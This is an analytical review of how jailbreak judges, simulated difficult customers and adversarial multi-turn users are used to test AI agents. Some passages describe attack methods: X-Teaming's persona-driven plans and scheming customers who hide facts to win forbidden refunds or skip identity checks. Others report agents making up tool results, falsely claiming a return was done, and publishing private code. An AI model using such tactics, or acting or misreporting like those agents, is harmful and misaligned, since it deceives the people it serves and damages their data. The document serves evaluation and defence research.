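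If the judge wrongly marked 2% of failed prompts as successes, about 130 of the 437 successes counted in PCAP's Llama run would really be failures. The 2% is hypothetical, because Morasso and colleagues do not report the judge's actual false-positive rate.

False alarms may not be independent either. A judge that misclassifies one kind of reply may do so every time. If an attacker uses the judge's score to choose its next prompt, it can drift towards prompts that elicit those replies, and false alarms will then accumulate faster than the formula predicts.

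Comparisons between targets suffer too, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes caught × *α*) + (false-positive rate × (1 − *α*))

*Comparison requires valid measurement* uses an example to show that a judge's equal accuracy on two systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Both systems fail half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The judge flags replies more cautiously on one system, giving a measured failure rate of 46%, and more freely on the other, giving a rate of 60%.

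### The same replies under different judges

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 human-labelled replies. One was the HarmBench classifier, which was trained for this task, and the others were small general models given a short grading instruction. Precision is the share of flagged replies that people labelled harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged. These figures imply the success rates in the last column, which would all be about 45% if the judges' verdicts matched the human labels.

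| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR (share of replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Gao did not tune the grading instruction, and larger models might do better, so the lowest rows are not typical of all model judges. But a reader who saw only "3%" or "53%" could not tell that the replies were identical.

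Gao suggests multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the human figure. The correction doesn't help with the two Qwen judges, whose problem is that they miss harmful replies. Precision also has to be measured on a sample of the same attack on the same target. If a new target resists everything, every flagged reply is a false alarm, and the judge's precision is zero, however high it was on earlier targets.

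In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies that one judge had flagged as harmful. By their counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. The paper prints 78% beside that number, apparently by mistake, since the lowest harm rating was also the most common. They also tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average these did little better than guessing. Voting among judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

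All three studies used the HarmBench classifier. Its accuracy was about 90% in Gao's study and 88% on Mu's first set, but in the study by Schwinn and colleagues, its accuracy on unmodified requests was 45% with one target and 58% with another. Much of the difference is probably because Schwinn and colleagues excluded every reply the first judge had labeled safe, including the easy refusals. "Coin flip" is therefore too harsh a description of judges in general, but it is a fair warning about attack success rates, which count only flagged replies.

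Judges also disagree because they define success differently. According to Mu, the JailbreakRadar judge accepts incomplete or fictionalised content if it is relevant and adds something to the request. The StrongReject judge gives refusals a zero and scores other replies on how specific and convincing they are. A vague story about a crime could therefore count as a success under JailbreakRadar but score poorly under StrongReject.

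### What a kappa of 0.65 means

Morasso and colleagues had one person check a subset of their judge's verdicts and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, which they describe as strong. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each gave the same proportion of "harmful" verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means the raters agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means they agreed on every verdict.

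A kappa of 0.65 means that the raters agree on 82.5% of replies if both call half of them harmful, but on about 94% if both call only a tenth harmful, because chance agreement rises from 50% to 82%. Kappa doesn't show whether the judge's errors are false alarms or missed harm, and false alarms matter most in a search with dozens of attempts per goal.

Kappa becomes uninformative when nearly all the replies belong to one class. Gao had two people check 80 replies, and they agreed on 75. Nearly all the replies were harmful, so chance agreement was very high, and Gao reported the raw count instead of kappa. The same problem arises when a target refuses almost everything.

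PCAP's check also relied on a single annotator, so it could not measure how often two people would have disagreed. And because the target was also the judge, it may have overlooked the same harm both when responding and when judging.

### Varied words and varied attacks

PersonaTeaming bases its diversity scores on Self-BLEU, an adaptation of BLEU, which scores machine translations by their overlap with a reference translation. Self-BLEU instead measures how much each text overlaps with the others in the same set, and Deng and colleagues count that overlap in single words.

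A diversity score based on word overlap can overstate how much attacks differ. A plea from a worried grandmother and an order from a ship's captain share few words, but both may rely on role play. Deliberate misspelling, one of PCAP's strategies, lowers the overlap without adding a new idea. The score can also understate diversity. Deng and colleagues explain that prompts written with a fixed persona repeat details about that person, which lowers the score even if the arguments differ.

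PCAP's prompts for the same goal shared very few words, with a Self-BLEU of 0.02 to 0.08. Morasso and colleagues also compared the prompts' meanings using the cosine similarity of their embeddings, where 1 means the same direction, and found scores of 0.62 to 0.67. The prompts were much closer in meaning than in wording, as one would expect of prompts with a common goal.

Neither measure shows whether the harm varies, since fifty differently worded prompts may all elicit the same instructions. Strategies and kinds of harm need to be counted separately.

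### Comparing attacks on equal terms

A fair test of a persona would give both attackers the same goals, target, and number of queries, and report the success rate at several query budgets. People would check a sample of replies for each attacker and each target separately, including some that the judge had marked safe. The tester would also grade how serious the failures were. JADES partly does this by splitting a request into weighted questions and scoring the answer to each, but even a complete answer to a trivial request isn't a serious failure, so the goals need grading too.

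The cost of finding a jailbreak is easier to interpret than a bare success percentage because it includes the effort. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested flagship models in July 2026 with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 guided by experts. None of the attacks adapted to the target. A jailbreak counted as universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

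The results also support using ASR as a quick relative measure. Expert guidance raised the number of universal jailbreaks to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, even though it used half as many attempts. Grok was still the weaker of the two, and each model did badly in largely the same fields.

*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) found similar stability under a stricter standard of success. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, but the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. The study used only ten prompts, and asking one judge ten times removes its random errors but not its consistent ones.

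If a developer reruns the same attacks with the same judge after each change to a model, a fall in the attack success rate from 40% to 10% is useful to know about even if neither number is exact, but a fall from 12% to 10% could easily be noise. One transcript of a failure, checked by a person, is enough to show that the failure is possible.

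## Simulations of difficult customers with legitimate requests

When a simulated customer wants something legitimate, a tester can avoid many of the judging problems that affect attack success rates. If the customer asked for two train tickets for Sunday, a program can check the booking database to see whether the agent booked them. The hard part is simulating a customer who is difficult to deal with but still asks for something the agent can deliver.

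### τ-bench and MultiWOZ

τ-bench is the set of customer-service tasks on which the airline test with the scheming traveller was built. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wrote 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, each with a simulated user, an agent with software tools, a written company policy and a database. The user simulator works from a private instruction that sets out the customer's identity, wishes and sometimes mood. In one retail task, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If she can only do one of the two, she wants whichever saves more money, and she is "in debt and sad today, but very brief".

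The agent sees the policy and the conversation but not that instruction. It can read or change records only through its tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent's replies included any figures the customer needed.

This only works if each task has a single correct outcome. If the instruction doesn't say which card Mei prefers, two good agents could leave the database in different states. Yao and colleagues therefore ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no more ambiguities. The check can still pass an agent that broke a rule, for instance by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. The retail tasks also test the company's rules only lightly. When the researchers took the policy away from GPT-4o, its success rate fell by 22.4 percentage points on the airline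 tasks but by only 4.4 on the retail ones, where common sense is usually enough.

A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the user can also use tools, as in technical support. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes this as a more realistic "dual-control" setting.

*MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) is an older dataset that originally had no simulated user. It contains 10,438 written conversations in which crowdworkers played tourists in Cambridge and clerks with access to a database. Each tourist had a list of requests, such as a four-star hotel for three people, and sometimes an impossible request with a fallback. Shim and colleagues turned these goals into a test for agents by adding 11 tools and a check of the final database, and used 89 tasks that require more than one kind of booking.

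### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Suppose an agent attempts the same task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. Programmers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, because they can run several versions of a program and keep one that works. A customer gets only one attempt. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed. The estimates for one task are

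pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 runs has a pass@1 of 0.8. Only one of the five ways to choose four of those runs leaves out the failure, so its pass^4 is 1/5, or 0.2. Its pass@4 is 1, because any four runs include a success. With five runs, a single task can only have a pass^4 of 1, 0.2 or 0, so the benchmark average depends heavily on how many tasks the agent never fails. If every attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, the average pass^4 over many tasks would be about 0.8^4, or 0.41.

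GPT-4o solved 61.2% of the retail tasks in 2024, but its pass^8, the rate at which it solved the same task in all eight trials, was below 25%. The simulated user words the same request differently in each trial, so the drop partly reflects how sensitive the agent was to wording.

### Why simulated customers are too easy

Developers train assistant models to be clear, patient and helpful, so the models tend to play customers with the same traits. These customers offer the details the agent needs and accept reasonable suggestions. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) calls this "benevolence bias". *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) adds that such models also vary too little. It cites work by Naous and colleagues, who trained a model to write more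 realistic user messages and found that agents did significantly worse with it. Direct comparisons of simulators with real users test these claims better than any benchmark score can.

Telling a model to be difficult is not enough to simulate a difficult customer. Shim and colleagues compared their simulator with one that only had the difficult behaviour described in its prompt, testing both on MultiWOZ with an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini. Prompting for impatience and incomplete messages lowered the agent's success rate from 93.5% with a cooperative customer to 92.4%. With Shim and colleagues' simulator, the same combination lowered it from 92.7% to 80.1%. Human annotators also judged their simulator's customers more realistic than the prompted ones in about 70% of comparisons, but these comparisons did not include real customers.

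### Four difficult behaviours and a goal that survives them

Shim and colleagues took their four behaviours from marketing research and logs of real chatbot conversations. They left out physical abuse, fraud and toxic content. Separate model calls produce each behaviour:

- **Unavailable services.** A model reads the customer's goal and writes three extra requests that the agent's tools cannot fulfil. The customer wants them only if the agent can provide them, so the correct final booking stays the same.
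- **Digression.** The program picks a random persona, and a model writes a question, opinion or anecdote from that person's interests and adds it to the ordinary message.
- **Impatience.** Each failure or delay makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the customer stays cynical. A delay means that the agent has all the details and still hasn't finished.
- **Incomplete messages.** A model rewrites the message in the clipped style of real chat logs, or the program cuts it off partway.

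The component that tracks the customer's details keeps the goal intact. If a message is cut off, the lost details count as unsent. If the customer tries to leave early, the program adds the missing details to the last message. Another check stops the customer from leaving while the agent still has to act.

The table covers two of the five tested agents and shows the share of runs in which each reached the correct final state. The last column averages the relative losses of all five agents on both benchmarks.

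| Simulated user | GPT-4.1-mini, MultiWOZ | GPT-4.1-mini, τ-bench | Qwen3-235B, MultiWOZ | Qwen3-235B, τ-bench | Mean relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 92.7% | 45.5% | 77.8% | 41.4% | |
| Unavailable services | 89.3% | 41.7% | 62.4% | 36.8% | 12.3% |
| Digression | 89.3% | 39.5% | 57.3% | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| Impatience | 90.7% | 45.1% | 69.4% | 37.6% | 10.6% |
| Incomplete messages | 88.2% | 45.4% | 69.9% | 39.3% | 17.7% |

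Small talk from simulated customers hurt performance more than anger did. GPT-4.1-mini handled each behaviour well on its own, but its MultiWOZ score fell to 76.1% when customers both digressed and sent incomplete messages.

### How the agents failed

Each behaviour tended to cause a different kind of mistake. When customers asked for unavailable services, several agents repeatedly looked up the same tool instructions. Qwen3-235B made up tool results instead, about 1.1 times per MultiWOZ conversation compared with 0.3 for cooperative customers. Digressing customers distracted agents, which more often finished without making a booking.

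Impatient customers mainly made agents apologize more. With GPT-4.1-mini on MultiWOZ, apologies rose from 1% to 14% of the agent's messages. Each apology uses one of the agent's 30 permitted steps and may anger the customer further by adding a delay. When customers sent incomplete messages, agents invented settings for their tools. This happened almost only on MultiWOZ, where agents have to look up how each tool works. On τ-bench, they get the full instructions at the start.

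The step limit doesn't explain the losses. When Shim and colleagues raised it to 50 for the two weakest agents, Qwen3-30B still succeeded less often with digressing customers (34.6% of runs) than with cooperative ones (47.8%).

Another design choice matters more for call centres: Shim and colleagues removed τ-bench's usual option to transfer customers to a person, because agents overused it. In 240 preliminary runs, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 cooperative customers and 87 impatient ones. The measured losses therefore apply to agents that can't transfer customers, whereas a company may well want its angriest customers to reach a person.

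Training on conversations with difficult customers helped a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, serve both difficult and cooperative customers. After training on 1,308 successful conversations with cooperative customers, the model succeeded with 91.6% of such customers but only 61.2% of those who wanted unavailable services. When difficult customers made up 60% of the same number of training conversations, these rates rose to 93.5% and 85.7%. The difficult customers in the test came from the same simulator as the training data, so the improvement may be smaller with real ones.

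### How StressSim searches for a difficult customer

A fixed list of behaviours only finds the weaknesses its designers thought of. StressSim, the method that Sharma and colleagues developed, instead searches for a way of talking that makes a particular agent fail at a particular task. Its simulated customer has three parts, each run by a language model:

1. The goal tracker divides the customer's goal into sub-goals and marks each as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error.
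2. The turn planner reads the conversation and the tracker's list. It decides what the customer will reveal or ask next, in what tone, with what mistakes, and whether to end the conversation.
3. The utterance generator turns that plan into one message. It sees only the plan.

The search changes only the planner's instructions. These may contain tactics, such as revealing a detail late, but no facts from the task, so the planner can't memorise a message that happens to work.

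A conversation must also be valid. The customer has to state or confirm every necessary detail before the agent supplies it. Judge models then check that the customer sounds natural, doesn't contradict earlier statements, doesn't block progress, doesn't repeat things too much and is really trying to reach the goal. Failing any of these makes the whole conversation invalid.

The search looks for instructions that make the agent complete as few sub-tasks as possible, with a large penalty for an invalid conversation. For a task with *m* sub-tasks, the score is

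*R* = −(*S*₁ + … + *S*ₘ)/*m* − *β*(1 − *V*)

*S*ⱼ is 1 if the agent completed sub-task *j* and 0 otherwise, and *V* is 1 if the conversation is valid and 0 otherwise. Sharma and colleagues set *β* to 5. If the agent completes two of four sub-tasks in a valid conversation, the score is −0.5. If it completes none because the customer withheld the date, the conversation is invalid and the score is −5, so a simulated customer cannot raise the score by making the task impossible.

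For each task, the program tries several sets of instructions in one conversation each and keeps the valid ones with the highest scores. Another model reads the conversations and writes variations, and this repeats until the program has run 20 trial conversations. Sharma and colleagues then measured pass@k and pass^k on five valid conversations per task, discarding and rerunning invalid ones.

They also varied *β* and reported a small trade-off, in which customers were milder but more often valid at *β* = 10 than at *β* = 2. This may be mostly chance. The first part of the score never falls below −1, so any *β* above 1 ranks every valid conversation above every invalid one. The difference in first-attempt validity, 98% compared with 90%, is four tasks out of 50.

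### StressSim's results and its losses

The table gives pass^4 for 50 tasks per benchmark. The "standard" customer has the goal but no difficult behaviour. The handwritten customers are the four from Shim and colleagues. GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, simulated every customer.

| Benchmark | Agent | Standard | Harshest handwritten | StressSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.532 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
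| MultiWOZ | Kimi K2.6 | 0.820 | 0.208 | 0.384 |
| MultiWOZ | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.916 | 0.160 | 0.620 |
| τ-bench retail | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.076 | 0.044 | 0.000 |
| τ-bench retail | Kimi K2.6 | 0.320 | 0.168 | 0.000 |
| τ-bench retail | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.320 | 0.144 | 0.100 |
| τ-bench airline | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| τ-bench airline | Kimi K2.6 | 0.200 | 0.148 | 0.072 |
| τ-bench airline | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.244 | 0.156 | 0.076 |

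On the retail tasks, StressSim made every agent much less reliable. Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass^4 fell from 0.320 to 0.100, while its pass@1 fell less steeply, from 0.588 to 0.384. On the airline tasks, Kimi K2.6's pass@4 rose from 0.552 to 0.680 while its pass^4 fell, meaning it solved more tasks at least once but fewer consistently.

On MultiWOZ, the customer who asks for unavailable services was clearly harsher than StressSim with all three agents. Sharma and colleagues say that this customer's severity clearly reduced goal preservation, and with two agents only 80% and 84% of its conversations were valid at the first attempt. Yet with Gemini 98% were valid and the gap in pass^4 was the widest, so a likelier reason is that StressSim's search couldn't try this behaviour. Its published planner instructions forbid the customer to invent preferences or add new demands, which would rule out asking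 for a window seat.

The tactics it did find mostly concerned the order and form in which customers gave information. It found customers holding a detail back until a certain stage in 48% of the MultiWOZ instructions and 34% of the τ-bench ones. Half of the MultiWOZ instructions had the customer refer back to earlier details, as in "the same number of people", instead of repeating them. Anger seems to matter less here too. Gemini's retail pass^4 was slightly higher with the handwritten impatient customer (0.392) than with the standard one.

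### When the customer is at fault

These agents may fail because the simulated customer is unreasonable, and a human clerk might have failed too. Even ordinary simulated customers cause some failures. Yao and colleagues inspected 40 failed conversations and traced 4 to a typo or ambiguity in the customer's instruction. They also argued that real customers misunderstand policies and forget to check details, and that a good agent has to handle them.

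For StressSim, two people labelled 100 conversations using the judge's rules. They agreed well with the judge on overall validity (kappas of 0.68 and 0.84), but much less on whether the customer had supplied all the information. The published rates imply that the judge accepted 51 of the conversations, of which one annotator rejected five and the other three. If 6% to 10% of accepted conversations were invalid, and the agent failed in every one, Gemini's retail pass^4 would drop from 0.320 to between 0.21 and 0.25. It dropped to 0.100, so invalid conversations probably don't explain the whole drop. The error rate could be higher for StressSim's own customers, since the search keeps only customers the judge accepts and may therefore favour those it accepts wrongly.

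The published transcripts contain both agent errors and flaws in the simulated customers' messages. In one, Kimi K2.6 tells a customer that it has submitted a return but never calls the tool to submit it, which is the agent's fault however annoying the customer is. In another, a customer who has just booked a restaurant asks about times after 16:45 on Monday without saying that they mean train times. GPT-5.4-nano cancels the restaurant booking and makes a new one for Monday. The question was unclear, but a careful clerk would have asked before cancelling anything. In a third, a customer exchanging an office chair opens one message with "chef's knife ready", which sounds unnatural.

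Results from another agent are better evidence that the customers StressSim found for Gemini had not made the tasks impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol had a retail pass^4 of 0.304 with those customers and 0.296 with the standard customer. When the search targeted GPT-5.6 Sol itself, its pass^4 fell to 0.112.

The low starting scores are harder to explain. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 48% of the retail tasks with the standard customer, while GPT-4o, a far older model, solved 61.2% of the full retail set in 2024. Sharma and colleagues ran all the agents at low reasoning effort and used a small model as the customer, and either may have caused failures before the search began.

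### Worst cases and ordinary customers

For each retail task, StressSim's search chose the customer who was best at making Gemini fail, so the result doesn't mean that Gemini would serve real customers reliably only 10% of the time. Sharma and colleagues don't estimate how common such customers are. If one customer in a hundred behaved that way and the rest were like the standard customer, Gemini's average success rate would fall from 58.8% to about 58.6%, which would still mean about 2,000 extra failures per million customers. If half of them did, it would fall to 48.6%.

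The result is also not a true worst case. With 40 trial conversations instead of 20, Gemini's pass^4 stayed at 0.100 but its pass@4 fell from 0.668 to 0.568, and on MultiWOZ a handwritten customer outperformed the search. The result is more useful to a developer as a list of bugs than as a forecast, because an agent that reports a return it never made needs fixing even if the conversation that revealed the bug is rare.

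### Branching from the middle of a conversation

Shim and colleagues add whole behaviours, StressSim rewrites the customer's tactics, and DIVERT, the method in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, varies individual replies. None of them varies a single trait, such as impatience, in steps while holding everything else fixed, which would show how much of that trait an agent can handle.

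The program saves the full state of a conversation before each customer message. A model then picks the message whose replacement would most change what the agent does, and another model writes three alternatives that should keep the customer's intent. The program chooses the one least similar in meaning to the original and resumes from the saved state, so it doesn't have to regenerate the greeting and login.

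Branching brought modest gains. With GPT-OSS-120B as the agent on the airline tasks, six full conversations per task exposed failures in 40 tasks and used about 1.1 million tokens (the word fragments that models process). Two full conversations and four branches per task exposed failures in 43 tasks and used about 1.0 million tokens. The failure rate among branches doesn't estimate the agent's ordinary reliability, because the program is designed to branch where the agent is likely to change what it does.

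DIVERT also has weaker validity rules than StressSim. A judge model rated 25% of the rewritten customer messages and 28% of the originals as missing the task's intent, but the program didn't discard them. In the published example, a customer wants to cancel a flight and has no proof of insurance. In the rewritten message, the customer supplies a confirmation number, and the agent cancels the flight even though its records show no insurance. The agent failed, but the customer looks more like someone trying to get around a rule than a difficult customer with a legitimate request.

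## Simulations of users with harmful aims

The simulated users in this group of tests want something the target should refuse, such as dangerous instructions, a forbidden refund or somebody else's files, whereas difficult customers want something the agent should provide. Users with harmful aims usually have several messages to get what they want.

### Why a conversation can fail where one message does not

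A target processes each new message along with the earlier ones. This lets a user build trust with harmless questions, spread a request over several turns so that no message looks alarming alone, and try another approach after a refusal. The user can also plead for sympathy or claim an authority that the target cannot check. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares conversations with single adversarial prompts for the same harmful goals and reports that messages that look benign individually can succeed in sequence. However, the single prompts came from a different attack method, so the two sets differ in more than length.

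An earlier refusal can also work against the attacker, because it stays in the text that the target reads. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites multilingual red-teaming by Singhania and colleagues in which the attack success rate (apparently the share of conversations) fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the target's first reply was a refusal. The refusal may not have caused all of that drop, because the target would probably have resisted those requests well anyway.

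### X-Teaming's planned conversations

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang et al., 2025) divides the attacker's work among several language models. A planner writes a set of plans for each harmful goal. Each plan gives the user a persona, a situation and an approach, and maps a route from a neutral topic to the goal. The attacker model follows the plan, adapting to the target's replies. A judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or an irrelevant answer) to 5 (full compliance). If the score drops, another component rewrites the message, up to four times. If the plan runs out before the turn limit, the planner extends it.

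The published personas include a journalist, a film director and a museum curator. They are hostile only in their aim, which they hide behind a respectable reason for asking.

The standard attack used ten plans per goal and up to seven turns per conversation. It succeeded on 94.3% of the HarmBench goals against GPT-4o and 98.1% against DeepSeek V3. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reputation for resisting attacks, Rahman and colleagues allowed 50 plans and ten turns, and the attack succeeded on 96.2%.

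Multi-turn attacks can be weaker than single-message ones. In the same comparison on GPT-4o, one single-message method achieved 70.5% of goals, while two older multi-turn methods achieved 46.0% and 17.5%.

Rahman and colleagues also varied three parts of their attack against a small Llama model that they had fine-tuned to resist multi-turn attacks. Lengthening the conversations from two turns to eight raised the success rate from 19.5% to 92.7% of goals. Using 40 plans instead of ten raised it from 70.7% to 97.6%, and allowing one rewrite of a failing message raised it from 70.7% to 92.7%. These percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 41 goals, so small differences mean little. The drop from 92.7% at eight turns to 87.8% at ten is only two goals. The three large gains are clear enough, but none of these tests removed the persona.

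### Assistants with company rules

*PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar et al., 2025) adapted X-Teaming to rules that a business might set for its assistant. For instance, an online learning platform might forbid its assistant to edit students' essays. GPT-4.1 wrote 300 policies for 30 industries, and the researchers kept 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone. A standard content filter flagged at most 0.4% of the replies to forbidden requests, so it would do little to enforce these rules.

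The Pluralistic Behavior Suite tests each target in three ways. In the first, the user openly asks for something forbidden in a single message. In the second, a scripted user makes two to four permitted requests and then a related forbidden one. In the third, a planner writes five strategies for each prohibition, and an attacker model pursues each one for up to seven turns, adapting to the replies. A judge scores the replies, counting only clear violations.

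The first two results columns below show the share of replies or conversations that broke a rule. The third shows the share of prohibitions that the target broke under at least one of the five strategies.

| Target | Single message | Scripted conversation | Adaptive attacker | Ceiling for 35 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% | 10% |
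| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% | 47% |

The last column is a rough check on how much repetition could explain. Five conversations of seven turns give the target up to 35 chances to break a rule, so the column shows the most that 35 separate messages could achieve at the single-message rate.

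Repetition could in principle account for all or nearly all of the adaptive attacker's success against the two Llama models, but not against the other four. GPT-4o broke 25.1% of the prohibitions, far more than the 7% that repetition could explain at most, so the attacker's planning and adaptation must have contributed to its success against that model.

A few permitted questions at the start seem to have little effect by themselves. In the scripted conversations, they raised the failure rate only for Llama 3.1 8B.

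The limits of five strategies and seven turns sacrifice some thoroughness to reduce cost, and a persistent user could try more. Varshney and colleagues found that most violations happened by the fourth turn, after which the chance of a new one declined. Testing more strategies would therefore probably reveal more violations than extending the conversations.

The exact rates are uncertain because two people checked only 26 of the judge's verdicts, all on GPT-4o. They agreed moderately with the judge (kappa 0.51) and more closely with each other (0.73). They rejected some of the violations the judge had flagged because the attack had drifted from the rule or the reply was merely generic or fictional.

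### Customers who want a forbidden exception

The airline traveller with the invented insurance is a simulated user with a harmful aim. Nakash and colleagues extended that test to five models, using each as both attacker and agent. Averaged over all pairings, the scheming customer succeeded in 61.1% of attempts and the plain customer in 46.7%. A model that attacked well did not necessarily resist attacks well. Qwen2.5 succeeded in 65.7% of its attempts as the attacker, close to the best rate, but as the agent it gave in to 71.2% of attempts, more than any other model.

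Knowledge of the policy was important to the attack. With GPT-4o on both sides, removing the component that picks out the relevant policy clauses lowered the success rate from 70.0% to 55.0%, while removing the one that lists facts to conceal lowered it only to 67.5%. The attacker's access to the full policy is therefore a significant assumption, although many companies publish their refund rules.

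The researchers built a second test from 30 retail tasks. The customers' requests were ordinary, but a new rule required the agent to verify a customer's identity before doing anything sensitive, and the attacker tried to get the agent to skip that step. With GPT-4o as the attacker, the scheme worked on a GPT-4o agent in 2.5% of attempts and on a Qwen2.5 agent in 31.7%, compared with 0% and 18.3% for the plain customer. The GPT-4o agent was far more reliable here than on the airline tasks, perhaps because it only had to make one fixed check and didn't have to judge whether a customer qualified for an exception. The paper's discussion gives higher figures, 6.7% and 46.7%, because it counts goals reached at least once in four attempts.

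Nakash and colleagues then tried three defences:

- telling the agent that the policy outranks anything a customer says;
- repeating the whole policy before each reply;
- repeating only the clauses relevant to the request.

The relevant clauses helped most, and the instruction about rank did little. But even with the best defence, the scheming customer reached more than 80% of the goals on the airline tasks when allowed four attempts at each.

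All three defences change only what the agent reads. The experiment didn't include a cancellation tool that checked eligibility itself. Such a tool would not depend on the agent's resistance to persuasion, and a company with strict refund rules would be sensible to start with one.

### Agents with tools and deceptive people

An agent that can use software may do damage beyond breaking a refund rule. *HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure such damage with both malicious and benign simulated users. It includes 132 scenarios in fields such as healthcare and finance. In one, a patient tries to get a controlled medicine without proper verification. The agent cannot see the user's goal or profile, and the user cannot see the agent's tools.

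GPT-4o played the users, invented the results of the agents' tool calls and judged the conversations. An agent could therefore "prescribe" a drug without a working prescription system. Across 12 models, 49% to 71% of conversations contained at least one kind of unsafe behaviour. Agents with tools generally did worst with malicious users. Benign users sometimes made agents safer by supplying missing information when asked.

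Zhou and colleagues also compared single messages with conversations in 39 scenarios adapted from three jailbreak collections. For one collection, GPT-4-turbo behaved unsafely up to three times as often in conversations. For the newest, conversations led to no more unsafe behavior than single messages. The researchers suspect that the model's training had covered the two older collections, which would make their single-message rates misleadingly low. They found 92% of the simulated users in a sample believable but warned against treating them as replacements for real people.

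*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) replaced the invented tool results with working software. The agent had a command line, files, a web browser and a messaging program inside a sealed environment with local copies of websites. It could delete data, leak passwords, publish private code or approve a fraudulent discount, and a program could inspect the damage afterwards. The 356 tasks covered eight kinds of harm, and some included simulated colleagues or customers with their own aims.

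Agents failed to reach the dangerous part of the task in 35% to 49% of runs, often because they got stuck on a website. The table excludes these runs. A model judged the agent's actions and reasoning, and the program checked for harmful changes to the environment.

| Agent | Unsafe according to the judge | Harmful change found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% |
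| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% |

o3-mini made harmful changes less than half as often as the judge called its behaviour unsafe. The difference includes failed attempts and harmful messages, which the program could not detect. The judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 safer than o3-mini, but Claude's runs ended in a harmful change more often. An agent that is better at using software may also be better at completing harmful actions, so agents can rank differently on the two counts.

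The judge appears to have missed many failures. In a sample of 100 runs with GPT-4o, people labelled 71.7% unsafe, while the judge labelled 35.9% unsafe. This is the opposite of the false-alarm problem in jailbreak tests. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that judges often overlooked cases where an agent carried out a harmful request without saying that it agreed.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 85.7% of tasks with benign users but in only 30% of those with openly malicious users. In one benign task, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program because that was the easiest way to make it work. When the user was benign but a third party was malicious, agents behaved unsafely in 44.9% to 69.2% of tasks, depending on the model. Several agents made a private code repository public because a dismissed employee asked them to.

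These differences don't isolate the effect of intent, because the tasks differed too. The researchers designed the benign tasks to offer an easy but unsafe shortcut, whereas the malicious ones often stated the harmful request openly. The results show that an agent can be good at refusing malicious users and still act carelessly on benign tasks. The newest model tested was GPT-5, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

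### The same request in a different manner

In most of these tests, the hostile user also has a plan, several turns or extra attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) argues that a multi-turn attack may do better because of its prompts, its way of choosing the next move or a larger search. X-Teaming's ablations support this, since extra turns, extra plans and rewriting each produced a large gain. A wider search also finds failures when the user has no harmful aim, as branching did in Nakash and colleagues' tests of ordinary customer service.

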